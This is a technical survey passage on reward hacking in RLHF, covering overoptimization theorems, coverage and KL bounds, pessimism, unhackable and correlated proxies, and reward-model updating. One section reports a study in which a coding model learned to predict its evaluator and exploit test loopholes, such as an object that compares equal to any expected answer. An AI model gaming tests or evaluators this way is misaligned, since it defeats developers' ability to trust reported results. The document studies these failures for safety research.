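Best-of-n satisfies the first two conditions, because the winner's percentile has density $n u^{n-1}$. The theorem implies that average true reward has at most one turning point as selection strengthens, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

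As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose the average true reward at percentile $u$ is

$$r(u) = u - 0.5\,u^{10} + 0.1\,u^{100}.$$

This example satisfies every assumption. Under best-of-n, the average of $u^k$ is $n/(n+k)$, so average true reward is easy to calculate. It rises to 0.676 at $n = 7$, falls to 0.585 at about $n = 140$, and then climbs towards 0.6, so it has two turning points. The published proof uses a classical result to count how often a function changes sign. That result is about fixed functions, but the function in the proof changes with the strength of selection.

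For best-of-n, a narrower version does hold. If $r(u)$ itself turns at most once, then so does average true reward. The rate at which average true reward changes with $n$ is

$$\int_0^1 r'(u)\, u^n\, (-\log u)\, du.$$

Suppose $r$ rises up to percentile $u_0$ and falls after it. Dividing the integral by $u_0^n$ doesn't change its sign. Then, as $n$ grows, the positive part, from percentiles below $u_0$, shrinks and the negative part grows in magnitude, so once the total is negative, it stays negative as $n$ increases further.

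If the reward model has one error that worsens steadily, such as a bias toward length, true reward probably changes direction only once, but with several unrelated errors that take effect at different scores, it may change direction more than once. Khalaf and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the stopping point from a sample of proxy and true scores, and a developer could use the same sample to check how often true reward changes direction. None of this covers a reinforcement learning run, where the policy may not pass through such an orderly family of distributions.

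### Learning to predict the evaluator

In best-of-n sampling, the policy doesn't change or learn anything about the reward model, but the selection step favors responses that the reward model overrates. In reinforcement learning, the policy can come to exploit errors while learning almost nothing about the reward model. When the policy produces an overrated response by chance, the algorithm makes similar responses more probable, and after enough repetitions the policy produces them regularly.

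A policy can also learn to predict what the evaluator will accept and choose its response accordingly. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey between amplifying surface features, such as length or flattery, and treating the evaluator as something separate from the task. The theorems about KL divergence hold in both cases, because they don't depend on how the policy found its responses. But a policy that can predict the evaluator may need fewer lucky samples to find an error, and may find new errors quickly after the developer has fixed the old ones. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models were capable of deliberate manipulation, and cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that are.

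Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tried to measure when this kind of prediction develops. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming-contest problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three known loopholes. One loophole let a solution pass by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. A complete test program supplied the gold reward. Beigi and colleagues counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the gold tests.

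At saved points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5. Human annotators audited 600 grades and agreed with 92% of them after the researchers reduced the scale to high or low.

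The average grades rose in that order, crossing the researchers' threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Frequent hacking began only at about step 164, and by the end 65% of solutions were hacks. The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12.

Beigi and colleagues combined the three measures into one, the share of known hacks for which the model's answers to all three questions earned at least a 4. It predicted later hacking better than current hacking alone did. Among saved models that hacked less than 5% of the time, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 37% for those with a high combined measure and 5% for those with a low one.

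The wording of the questions may explain part of this. They mention a "limited proxy evaluator" and ask for a mechanism, so a good grade requires general skill at reviewing code as well as anything the model learned about this particular reward. Some evidence suggests that general skill is not the full explanation. When training continued with random rewards, the combined measure fell from 0.74 towards 0.15, although random rewards may also have damaged the model's ability to answer. In a separate test, removing the directions in the model's internal activations that were associated with high grades lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. The removal also made ordinary failures more common.

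In the experiments most relevant to updating an evaluator, Beigi and colleagues started from step 180, when about 40% of solutions were hacks, closed two of the three loopholes, and continued training. Within 60 steps, 85% to 91% of the hacks used the remaining loophole. Blind selection would produce the same shift, since only that loophole still earned a reward. But the model's answers began to describe the loophole 12 to 17 steps before its use increased, which is better evidence that more than blind selection was involved.

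In another branch, the gold reward replaced the proxy. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined measure stayed at about 0.73. When the flawed proxy was restored after 80 steps, hacking became frequent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The policy had already practised these hacks, so it could have returned to them quickly without being able to predict the evaluator. Either way, 80 steps of the gold reward suppressed the hacking without removing what made it easy to relearn.

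Beigi and colleagues used only test programs with loopholes they had chosen in advance, and they note that learned evaluators may behave differently. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed little of either effect, with a combined measure of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%. An instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had the highest combined measure in the comparison, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time. A model can therefore be good at explaining how to fool an evaluator without fooling it at every opportunity.

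## What can be guaranteed if the reward model is never updated?

If the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, it is possible to bound how far the policy's average score can exceed its average true reward. The bound depends on how accurate the reward model was on the labelled responses and how far the policy has moved from them. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves a simple bound of this kind.

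### The coverage bound

Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the reward model's score, both between 0 and 1, and let $e = \hat r - r^*$ be the error. The distribution $D_{\text{train}}$ describes the prompts and responses behind the reward model's training data. The distribution $D_\pi$ describes the prompts the policy receives in use and the responses it gives. The gap between the policy's average score, $\hat J(\pi)$, and its average true reward, $J^*(\pi)$, is the average error on its own responses:

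$$\hat J(\pi) - J^*(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e].$$

If both values include the KL penalty, it cancels.

The developer knows something about the error only on the labelled distribution, so the proof rewrites the gap as an average over that distribution. Each response's error then carries a weight $w = D_\pi / D_{\text{train}}$, which is how many times more probable the response has become. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, gives

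$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w\,e]\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w^2]}}_{C}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]}.$$

The first factor, the coverage coefficient $C$, equals $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $w^2$ minus 1. The second factor is the reward model's root mean squared error on the labelled distribution. When the two distributions agree, $C$ is 1. If the policy can produce something that had no chance of appearing in the labelled data, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

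Suppose a prompt has three types of response, and the reward model misjudges only the rarest.

| Response type | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the trained policy | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Training raises the average score from 0.513 to 0.705, while the average true reward falls from 0.505 to 0.305, leaving a gap of 0.4.

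On the reference policy's responses, the mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.8², or 0.0064, and its root is 0.08. That looks respectable on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared coverage coefficient is

$$\frac{0.45^2}{0.90} + \frac{0.05^2}{0.09} + \frac{0.50^2}{0.01} \approx 25.25,$$

so the coefficient is about 5.03 and the bound is about 0.402. Nearly all of the 25.25 comes from type C, which became 50 times as probable.

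The bound is almost exact here because Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when the weights are proportional to the errors, and this policy moved its probability to the one response that the reward model overrates. Training against a score tends to shift probability in this way. For other policies the bound can be very loose, because it depends on the size of the errors but not on which responses have them. If training had moved 0.45 of the probability from A to B instead, the score and the true reward would both have risen by 0.045 and the gap would have stayed at 0.008, but the bound would have allowed a gap of 0.149.

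A developer mostly wants to know whether training improved on the reference policy. If the labelled responses came from that policy and the prompts haven't changed, the same argument limits the difference between the gain in score and the gain in true reward to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the standard deviation of the error. In the example, the score rose by 0.192 and the true reward fell by 0.2, so the difference is 0.392, which equals the limit. An advantage of this version is that adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

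Neither version is easy to apply. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the training error usually can't be determined from pairwise labels, because it depends on the true reward. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining a failure than for certifying a particular policy.

### Prompts, responses and the labelling budget

The coverage coefficient combines two kinds of shift, and Tang and colleagues separate them by proving that $C \le C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{policy}}$. The first factor compares the prompts in use with the labelled prompts. The second compares the policy's responses with the labelled responses on the prompt where they differ most.

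For example, suppose programming questions are 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of the prompts users send. Then $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is the square root of 0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9, or about 1.67. If the responses to every prompt had shifted as in the table, the limit on the overall coefficient would rise from 5.03 to about 8.4. The developer can remove the prompt factor by labelling prompts in the same proportions as users send them. Removing the response factor requires labels on different responses, or a policy that shifts less during training.

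In the full theorem, the developer estimates the policy's value from $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each. The sampling error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the term for reward error doesn't shrink, because the same reward model scores every additional response. Clipping extreme values when estimating the KL penalty adds another error term that more sampling doesn't reduce.

The paper's explicit rule for dividing a budget covers only these evaluation samples. If every response uses the same amount of the budget, the developer should sample one response to each new prompt. If processing a new prompt uses $c$ times as much of the budget as generating one response, the best number of responses per prompt is about $c^{2/3}$, or 1 if that is larger. For example, $c = 8$ gives four responses per prompt.

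Tang and colleagues give general guidance on preference labels but no formula. More of the same labels can reduce the training error, and labels on responses closer to the policy's can reduce the coverage coefficient $C$. The effect on $C$ is easy to calculate. If a fraction $m$ of the labelled responses come from a policy like the trained one, no weight can exceed $1/m$, so $C$ is at most $1/\sqrt{m}$. When $m$ is 10%, the coefficient in the example drops from 5.03 to 2.12.

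That drop doesn't improve the bound until the developer fits the reward model to the new labels. If the scores stay the same, the root mean squared error rises from 0.08 to 0.19, because type C now makes up 5.9% of the labelled responses. The bound is then 0.41, about the same as before. With better coverage, the error on type C adds enough to the loss for fitting to correct it.

### Why low training error is not enough

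A developer might instead keep the original data and train the reward model until its average error is tiny. Fluri et al. (2025) studied when this guarantees a good policy. They define a policy's regret as the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, divided by the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies. They measure the reward model's average error as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an error below ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit $L$.

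Their first result is encouraging. Any distribution that gives every response some probability is safe if ε is small enough. For a single prompt and a single reply, the sufficient condition they derive comes down to

$$\varepsilon < \frac{L \times p_{\min}}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest response in the data. Tasks with many steps add another factor, which is never more than 1.

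In the three-response example, $p_{\min}$ is 0.01, so keeping regret below 0.2 would require an average error below 0.0014 of the reward range. The reward model's average absolute error is 0.008 on true rewards that span 0.5, or 0.016 of the range, which is more than ten times too high. A policy that maximised the reward model's score would always give type C, the worst response. For a language model, the rarest responses are so improbable that no realistic amount of training could meet the condition. Fluri and colleagues show that their condition is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof could not loosen it much.

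They also prove a converse. For a given ε, the data are unsafe if some policy with regret of at least $L$ gives only responses whose total probability in the data is below ε. This is because a reward model can give those responses the highest scores, be right everywhere else, and still have an average error below ε.

Every data distribution is unsafe if there are enough separate ways to behave badly. If the error tolerance is $\varepsilon$ and there are $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies that share no responses, at least one policy's responses must have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can answer a dangerous question in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. A hundred such styles would be enough at an error tolerance of 1%.

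These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model could have a low training error, but they don't establish how likely ordinary training is to produce one. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory predicts, and they don't know how many failures in practice are caused by such reward models.

With a penalty for leaving the reference policy, a small enough training error guarantees lower regret than the reference policy has, provided that the data give every response some probability and the reference policy isn't already the best choice under the penalised true reward. But even with the penalty, the data are unsafe if they give the responses of a worst possible policy a total probability of at most $\varepsilon/(1+c)$, where the constant $c$ depends on the penalty, the regret limit and the task.

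Suppose a policy is trained with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and all responses but one have equal scores. If the remaining response has reference probability $p$, it must outscore the others by $\beta \log\frac{1-p}{p}$ to make up half of the optimal policy's output. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response with a probability of 1% needs a lead of 0.46, and one with a probability of one in a billion needs 2.07. If these leads come entirely from reward model error, the rarer response needs an error only about 4.5 times as large, even though it is ten million times less likely. That error adds about two parts in a billion to the average training error, compared with 0.005 for the more common response. If the developer caps scores between 0 and 1, the rarer response can't reach half of the output, because its lead can't exceed 1.

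### What a KL limit leaves open

Many developers monitor KL divergence, but a small KL divergence doesn't imply a small coverage coefficient. KL divergence is the average of $\log w$ over the policy's responses, whereas $1+\chi^2$ is the average of $w$ itself, so rare responses with very large weights can greatly increase $1+\chi^2$ while adding little to the KL divergence.

In the earlier case, a policy raises a response's probability from one in a billion to 1% at a KL divergence of only 0.15, and the coverage coefficient is about 316. With a training error of 0.08, the bound would allow a gap of 25, even though the gap cannot exceed 1. Choosing even rarer responses can make χ² arbitrarily large at the same KL divergence.

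A KL limit does give a cruder guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If true reward is measured on that scale, a KL divergence of 0.02 limits any fall in its average to 0.1, however bad the reward model is. But this bound reaches 1 at a KL divergence of 2, so it is useless at or above that value.

The penalty also limits χ² indirectly if scores lie between 0 and 1 and training finds the exact optimum. Training can then multiply any response's probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, so the coverage coefficient is at most $e^{1/(2\beta)}$. This is 2.7 for β = 0.5 and 148 for β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the reward model would need a root mean squared error below 0.0007 to keep the bound under 0.1.

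### Pessimism

Another approach, the pessimistic method, changes what the policy maximises by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each score. A response with a high but uncertain score then ranks below one with a slightly lower, well-supported score.

Suppose that, with high probability, every true reward lies within an allowance $u$ of its score, where $u$ can differ between responses. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average of $\hat r - u$, and let $\pi_0$ be any other policy. Then

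$$J^*(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - u] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r - u] \;\ge\; J^*(\pi_0) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[u].$$

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the allowance, and the middle step uses the choice of $\hat\pi$. If the data cover even one good policy well, that policy's allowance is small, and the pessimistic policy is nearly as good. A policy that maximises the plain score lacks this protection, because its possible loss also includes the allowance on its own responses, which the data may cover poorly.

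*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that, when a reward model is fitted to human comparisons, choosing the policy that scores best under the ordinary fit fails in some cases. A pessimistic version of this method achieves a nearly optimal rate with high probability, under an assumption about coverage.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain a similar guarantee by penalising χ² divergence. They prove that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overfitting in offline alignment, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Their method is a one-line change to direct preference optimisation. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that the trained policy is compared against (single-policy concentrability), which is far less demanding than covering every policy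 that training might reach.

The three-response example shows how the two penalties differ when β is 0.1 and the χ² penalty is $(\beta/2)\chi^2$, which nearly equals the KL penalty for small policy changes. Under the KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its score, and type C reaches 32% of the output. Under the χ² penalty, the weight is $1 + (\hat r - 0.513)/\beta$, which grows only linearly, and type C reaches 4.9%. The true reward is 0.385 under the KL penalty and 0.497 under the χ² penalty. Both are below the reference policy's 0.505 because neither penalty contains any information about which score is wrong.

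Pessimism preserves the guarantee in this example only if the allowance for type C is at least 0.8. Calculating the allowance from the number of labels can protect against errors caused by scarce data, because having few labels for type C may produce a wide allowance. If the reward model is misspecified, as in the length example, more labels shrink the allowance around the wrong score, so pessimism protects against misspecification only if the developer widens the allowance to cover it.

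### Proxies that never reverse a preference

All these bounds allow some error. A stricter requirement is that improving the score never makes the true reward worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if they rank at least one pair of policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

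Their first theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. On such a set, two unhackable reward functions must rank all policies identically, unless one gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies whose true reward is within any fixed distance of the best. Considering only good policies therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

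An example with one prompt and three responses shows why. Each policy is a point in a triangle, and its average true reward and average score are both linear functions of its position. Policies with equal true reward therefore lie on parallel lines, and so do policies with equal scores. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, then from any interior point some short step raises the score and lowers the true reward.

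The condition is extremely strict. If the score of type C is corrected from 0.9 to 0.11, it is only 0.01 too high, but the proxy is still hackable. Moving from the reference policy's probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.405, 0.485 and 0.11 raises the score by 0.0005 and lowers the true reward by 0.0005. Yet the policy that maximises this proxy always gives type B, which is the right answer. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice.

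The theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models either. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so adjusting the parameters can reach only some of the policies near any given one, and these reachable policies contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets without open subsets, one of which allows an unhackable simplified reward, but they don't fully explain when this is possible.

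For finite sets of policies, their second theorem is more hopeful. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a slight error in its original statement. The corrected version represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions discounted. If these points don't all lie on one straight line, then for any true reward there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same value.

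The original theorem required only that at least two of the policies differ. This is not enough when there are exactly two policies, which always lie on one line. A proxy that distinguishes between them either ranks them correctly and is equivalent to the true reward, or reverses their order, which makes the proxy and the true reward a hackable pair. With more policies the extra condition usually holds, and the correction leaves the original paper's main conclusions intact.

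The proxy may differ from the true reward by treating unequal policies as equal. For example, if the only policies are always giving A, always giving B and always giving C, with true rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, then a proxy that scores A and B at 0.6 and C at 0.1 never reverses a ranking. The same proxy does reverse a ranking when policies can mix A, B and C. A policy that gives B 85% of the time and C 15% of the time has a true reward of 0.525, which is higher than the 0.5 for always giving A, but the proxy scores the mixture at 0.525 and always giving A at 0.6.

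Skalse and colleagues also consider a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning two of them is unhackable. Rewarding it only for cleaning the attic is hackable, because a clean attic would score higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A developer choosing among a few saved versions of a policy also has a finite set. But the theorem shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the developer's reward model may well be a different one.

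### Requiring only correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more practical definition, based on how developers choose proxies. It requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is normally the reference policy. The proxy can therefore be wrong by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows. An optimised policy counts as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's, so a policy can be mediocre without counting as reward hacking.

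Let ρ be the correlation, and let $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma^*$ be the standard deviations of the score and the true reward under the base policy. Write $\Delta\hat J$ and $\Delta J^*$ for the optimised policy's gains over the base policy in score and true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\Delta J^*}{\sigma^*} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta\hat J}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

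The argument splits the standardised score into ρ times the standardised true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. Cauchy–Schwarz limits how much the policy can gain from the remainder, as in the bound of Tang and colleagues.

The theorem doesn't apply to the original three-response example, where the correlation under the reference policy is about −0.32. The reference policy mostly gives type A, so rewards vary little, and one badly overrated response in a hundred is enough to make the correlation negative. If type C's probability is 0.001 and type B's is 0.099, the correlation becomes 0.70. Moving half of type A's probability to type B is then guaranteed to gain at least 0.014, and it actually gains 0.045. For the trained policy in the table, the theorem doesn't guarantee improvement, only that any fall is at most 0.25, and the actual fall is 0.20.

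To use the theorem, a developer would choose the policy with the highest guaranteed gain. This method can't lead to hacking if the developer knows ρ, because keeping the base policy guarantees a gain of zero. But it may not improve on the base policy. Estimating ρ requires human judgements, and a sample of the base policy's responses could easily miss an error as rare as the one in the example.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings. In the language model setting, where a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward, the base policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. These are medians over five runs, each at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer normally couldn't find. The difference between the penalties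 is smaller than the 0.27 standard deviation of the KL results, so it is weak evidence that χ² is better, although the χ² results varied less between runs.

The choice of what to compare mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a diabetes simulation, a policy could stay close to the base policy's choices by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised divergence between the situations and actions that the two policies produce over time. With the χ² penalty, this improved the true reward from −72.6 thousand to −47.6 thousand, while penalising only the choice of action gave −74.8 thousand. Training on the true reward reached −43.4 thousand. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a language model gives a single response to a prompt, but not when it uses tools or holds a long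 conversation.

### Does finite evaluation make exploitation inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim that some exploitation is unavoidable under any alignment method. They take as axioms that quality has several dimensions, that an evaluation system reports fewer dimensions than quality has, that the agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and that its total effort is limited.

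These axioms don't imply the conclusion. Suppose quality has ten dimensions, the true objective is a weighted sum of them, and the evaluator's score equals that sum. The score is one number instead of ten, so the evaluator satisfies the second axiom, and the other three can hold as well. But a policy that maximises the score also maximises the true objective.

Wang and Huang consider the similar objection that one overall score could cover everything. They reply that a single score lets the agent improve in only one direction and leaves the others uncontrolled. But a single score, though it loses information about quality, may still keep the information needed for optimisation. If the one direction it controls is the direction that improves the true objective, no other control is necessary.

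The result also assumes that the agent divides its effort by giving each evaluated dimension a weight of $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$ and each unevaluated dimension only $(1-\lambda) w_i$. Here $w_i$ is the dimension's true importance, $r_i$ is its positive weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. The evaluator in the counterexample breaks this assumption because it gives every dimension its proper weight.

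Under this assumption, and with diminishing returns to effort, the agent puts too little effort into the unevaluated dimensions, and overall quality is lower than it could be. Suppose two dimensions are equally important, quality in each grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluator covers only the first, with the correct weight. If λ is 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the first dimension instead of 50%, and loses about 5% of the attainable quality. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the underlying result about employees and measurable tasks in 1991, as Wang and Huang acknowledge.

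Some of the further claims fail even within this model, including the claim that the agent puts too much effort into any dimension whose evaluation weight exceeds its true importance. A counterexample has three equally important dimensions, with λ still at 0.5. The evaluator weights the first at 1.2 times its importance, weights the second at 5 times, and ignores the third. The first then gets 12% of the effort instead of one third, because so much goes to the second.

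Wang and Huang also argue that exploitation grows without bound as agents gain tools, because the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools (their fifth axiom) and evaluation doesn't keep up. Under their assumptions, the share of dimensions that the evaluator covers does fall towards zero, but their proof also needs the damage to grow as that share falls, which they don't establish. In the square-root example, with many equally important dimensions and correct weights on the evaluated ones, the agent loses 5.1% of attainable quality when 50% of dimensions are unevaluated, 3.5% when 90% are, and 0.5% when 99% are. The loss shrinks because, in this example, the agent still gives unevaluated dimensions their proper relative importance, so an evaluator that covers very few dimensions barely distorts what the agent does.

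## Can a reward model be updated without new human labels?

A developer can update a reward model without new human labels, but the update needs another source of information. Researchers have tried three sources: the policy's probabilities, which show which of the old labels are now most relevant; the reward model's scores for new responses; and judgements generated by a separate language model.

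None of these sources contains people's judgements of the new responses. Suppose two groups of labellers agree about every summary of up to 150 words, but one group likes 200-word summaries best while the other always prefers the longer summary. If the existing labels cover only summaries of up to 150 words, both groups would have produced the same labels, and an update based on those labels and the policy's outputs would be wrong about long summaries for at least one group. Updating without new labels therefore works only if some assumption about human judgement is true, and the methods differ in what they assume.

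### Reweighting the old labels

The remedy in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is to count some of the old labels more than others. The weight of a labelled pair is its probability under the current policy $\pi_i$ divided by its probability under the reference policy:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

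The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ cancels out of the weights because it is the same whichever policy wrote the pair. The weighted average loss over the old pairs then estimates $L_{\pi_i}(\theta)$, the loss on the current policy's responses. The developer refits the reward model by minimising this average.

Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters fitted to $N$ weighted pairs and θ* the best parameters for the current policy. If the loss on a pair never exceeds $C_l$ and no weight exceeds $W$, then Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

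$$L_{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta) - L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*) \;\le\; W\left(4R_N + C_l\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}\,\right).$$

The Rademacher complexity $R_N$ measures how well reward models of the chosen type can fit random noise on $N$ pairs. If the parameters are bounded, $R_N$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, so with enough labels the refitted model does as well on the current policy's responses as any model of its type could. Ordinary fitting does not guarantee this when the model is misspecified.

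The largest weight, $W$, multiplies both terms, so if $W$ doubles, keeping the second term the same takes four times as many labels. The language model experiments in the paper used 278,496 labelled pairs. If scores never differ by more than 3, $C_l$ is about 3.05, and at 95% confidence the second term is about $0.016\,W$. That term reaches 0.69 when $W$ is about 44. A reward model that gives every response the same score also has a loss of 0.69, so beyond that point the theorem guarantees nothing better than a developer could get without any labels.

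Weights easily exceed 44 because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the policy makes each token of a 50-token summary 10% more probable, the summary becomes 117 times as probable, and a pair of such summaries has a weight of about 13,800. As a rule of thumb, the number of labels divided by their average squared weight estimates how many equally weighted labels they are equivalent to. In the three-response example, where the squared coverage coefficient was 25.25, the average squared weight of a pair is 25.25², or about 638, so 100,000 labelled pairs would be equivalent to about 157 equally weighted pairs.

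The method fails when the old and new responses don't overlap. In the length example, the labelled summaries have 50 to 150 words. If the policy now writes summaries of 250 to 350 words, every labelled pair has a weight of zero. Even if the developer put all the weight on the longest labelled summaries, the slope would fall only from 2 to about 1, far from the −2 that fits the new summaries. Language models satisfy the theorem's overlap condition in principle, but the labelled sample may still contain no responses like those the policy now writes.

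### How much the weights did in practice

To keep the weights from varying too much, Ackermann and colleagues flattened them in all their language model experiments. Writing $p_i$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the pair's probabilities under the two policies, the weight they used was

$$\left(\frac{p_i}{0.9\,p_{\mathrm{ref}} + 0.1\,p_i}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so the weight can't exceed 1.0023. A pair that has become a million times less probable still has a weight of 0.986. All the old labels therefore count almost equally, and the refitted model minimises nearly the same loss as the original one. The theorem is about exact weights, so we can infer little from it about this version. The paper used exact weights only in its small experiment with points in a square, where refitting every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

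The language models still improved. When a gold reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, three rounds raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. A 6.9-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. The gains on chat prompts were only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and judged the results instead, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

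Much of the gain probably came from moving the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy, which Ackermann and colleagues also did after each round. This let the policy move further from where it started. In a single-run comparison on summaries, ordinary training reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Changing the strength of the weighting had no consistent effect. Exponents of 0.001 and 0.01 both gave 74.3%, 0.003 gave 70.0% and 0.03 gave 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

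The remaining gain may come from replacing one reward model with another that makes different random errors. A refit with equal weights would test this, but the paper's ablations don't include one. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that even an exact correction wouldn't guarantee the best policy.

### Using unlabelled responses when there is no overlap

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, drop the requirement that old and new responses overlap. Their method, DIAL, trains the reward model to fit the old labels and to represent labelled and unlabelled responses so similarly that a second network can't distinguish them. It was designed to transfer preferences between subjects or languages. When they used it to transfer preferences from English answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese ones, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%.

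One theorem shows that a reward model's error on new responses is at most its error on labelled responses plus $K W_1/2$. $K$ limits how quickly scores change between similar responses, and the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ measures how far one set of responses would have to move to match the other. This distance is finite even when the two sets share no responses.

As stated, though, the theorem places no condition on what people prefer, and it fails when a small change reverses a preference. Suppose every labelled pair contains a thorough medical answer and a terse one, people prefer the thorough answer, and the reward model scores it 3 points higher. In the new pairs, the thorough answer has one wrong digit in a dose, so people prefer the terse one. If one digit can change the score by at most 0.1, the theorem limits the error to about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the actual error is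 about 0.95. The method may work for languages because translating an answer usually doesn't change how people rank it, but altering an answer to exploit the reward model does.

### Letting the evaluator label new responses

Another approach has the reward model label the policy's new responses itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that combines this with the policy's hidden states, the internal activations from which the policy predicts the next token. R2M passes each response's hidden states to the reward model's scoring layers and relies on them more as training goes on. Huang and colleagues found that responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, especially in the deeper layers.

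After each policy update, R2M takes a group of responses to the same prompt, marks the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and adjusts only the reward model's scoring layers to fit that pair. Another term in the loss spreads out the scores within each group, because they tend to be nearly identical late in training.

The hidden states add information about the responses, but the labels only repeat the reward model's existing ranking. In the length example, suppose the policy writes 250 to 350 words and the reward model's slope is 2. This labelling rule marks the longest summary in every group as preferred, although people would prefer the shortest. Fitting those labels makes the slope steeper, however steep it already is. Unless the training algorithm rescales the scores, the steeper slope also weakens the KL penalty, since doubling every score has the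 same effect as halving β.

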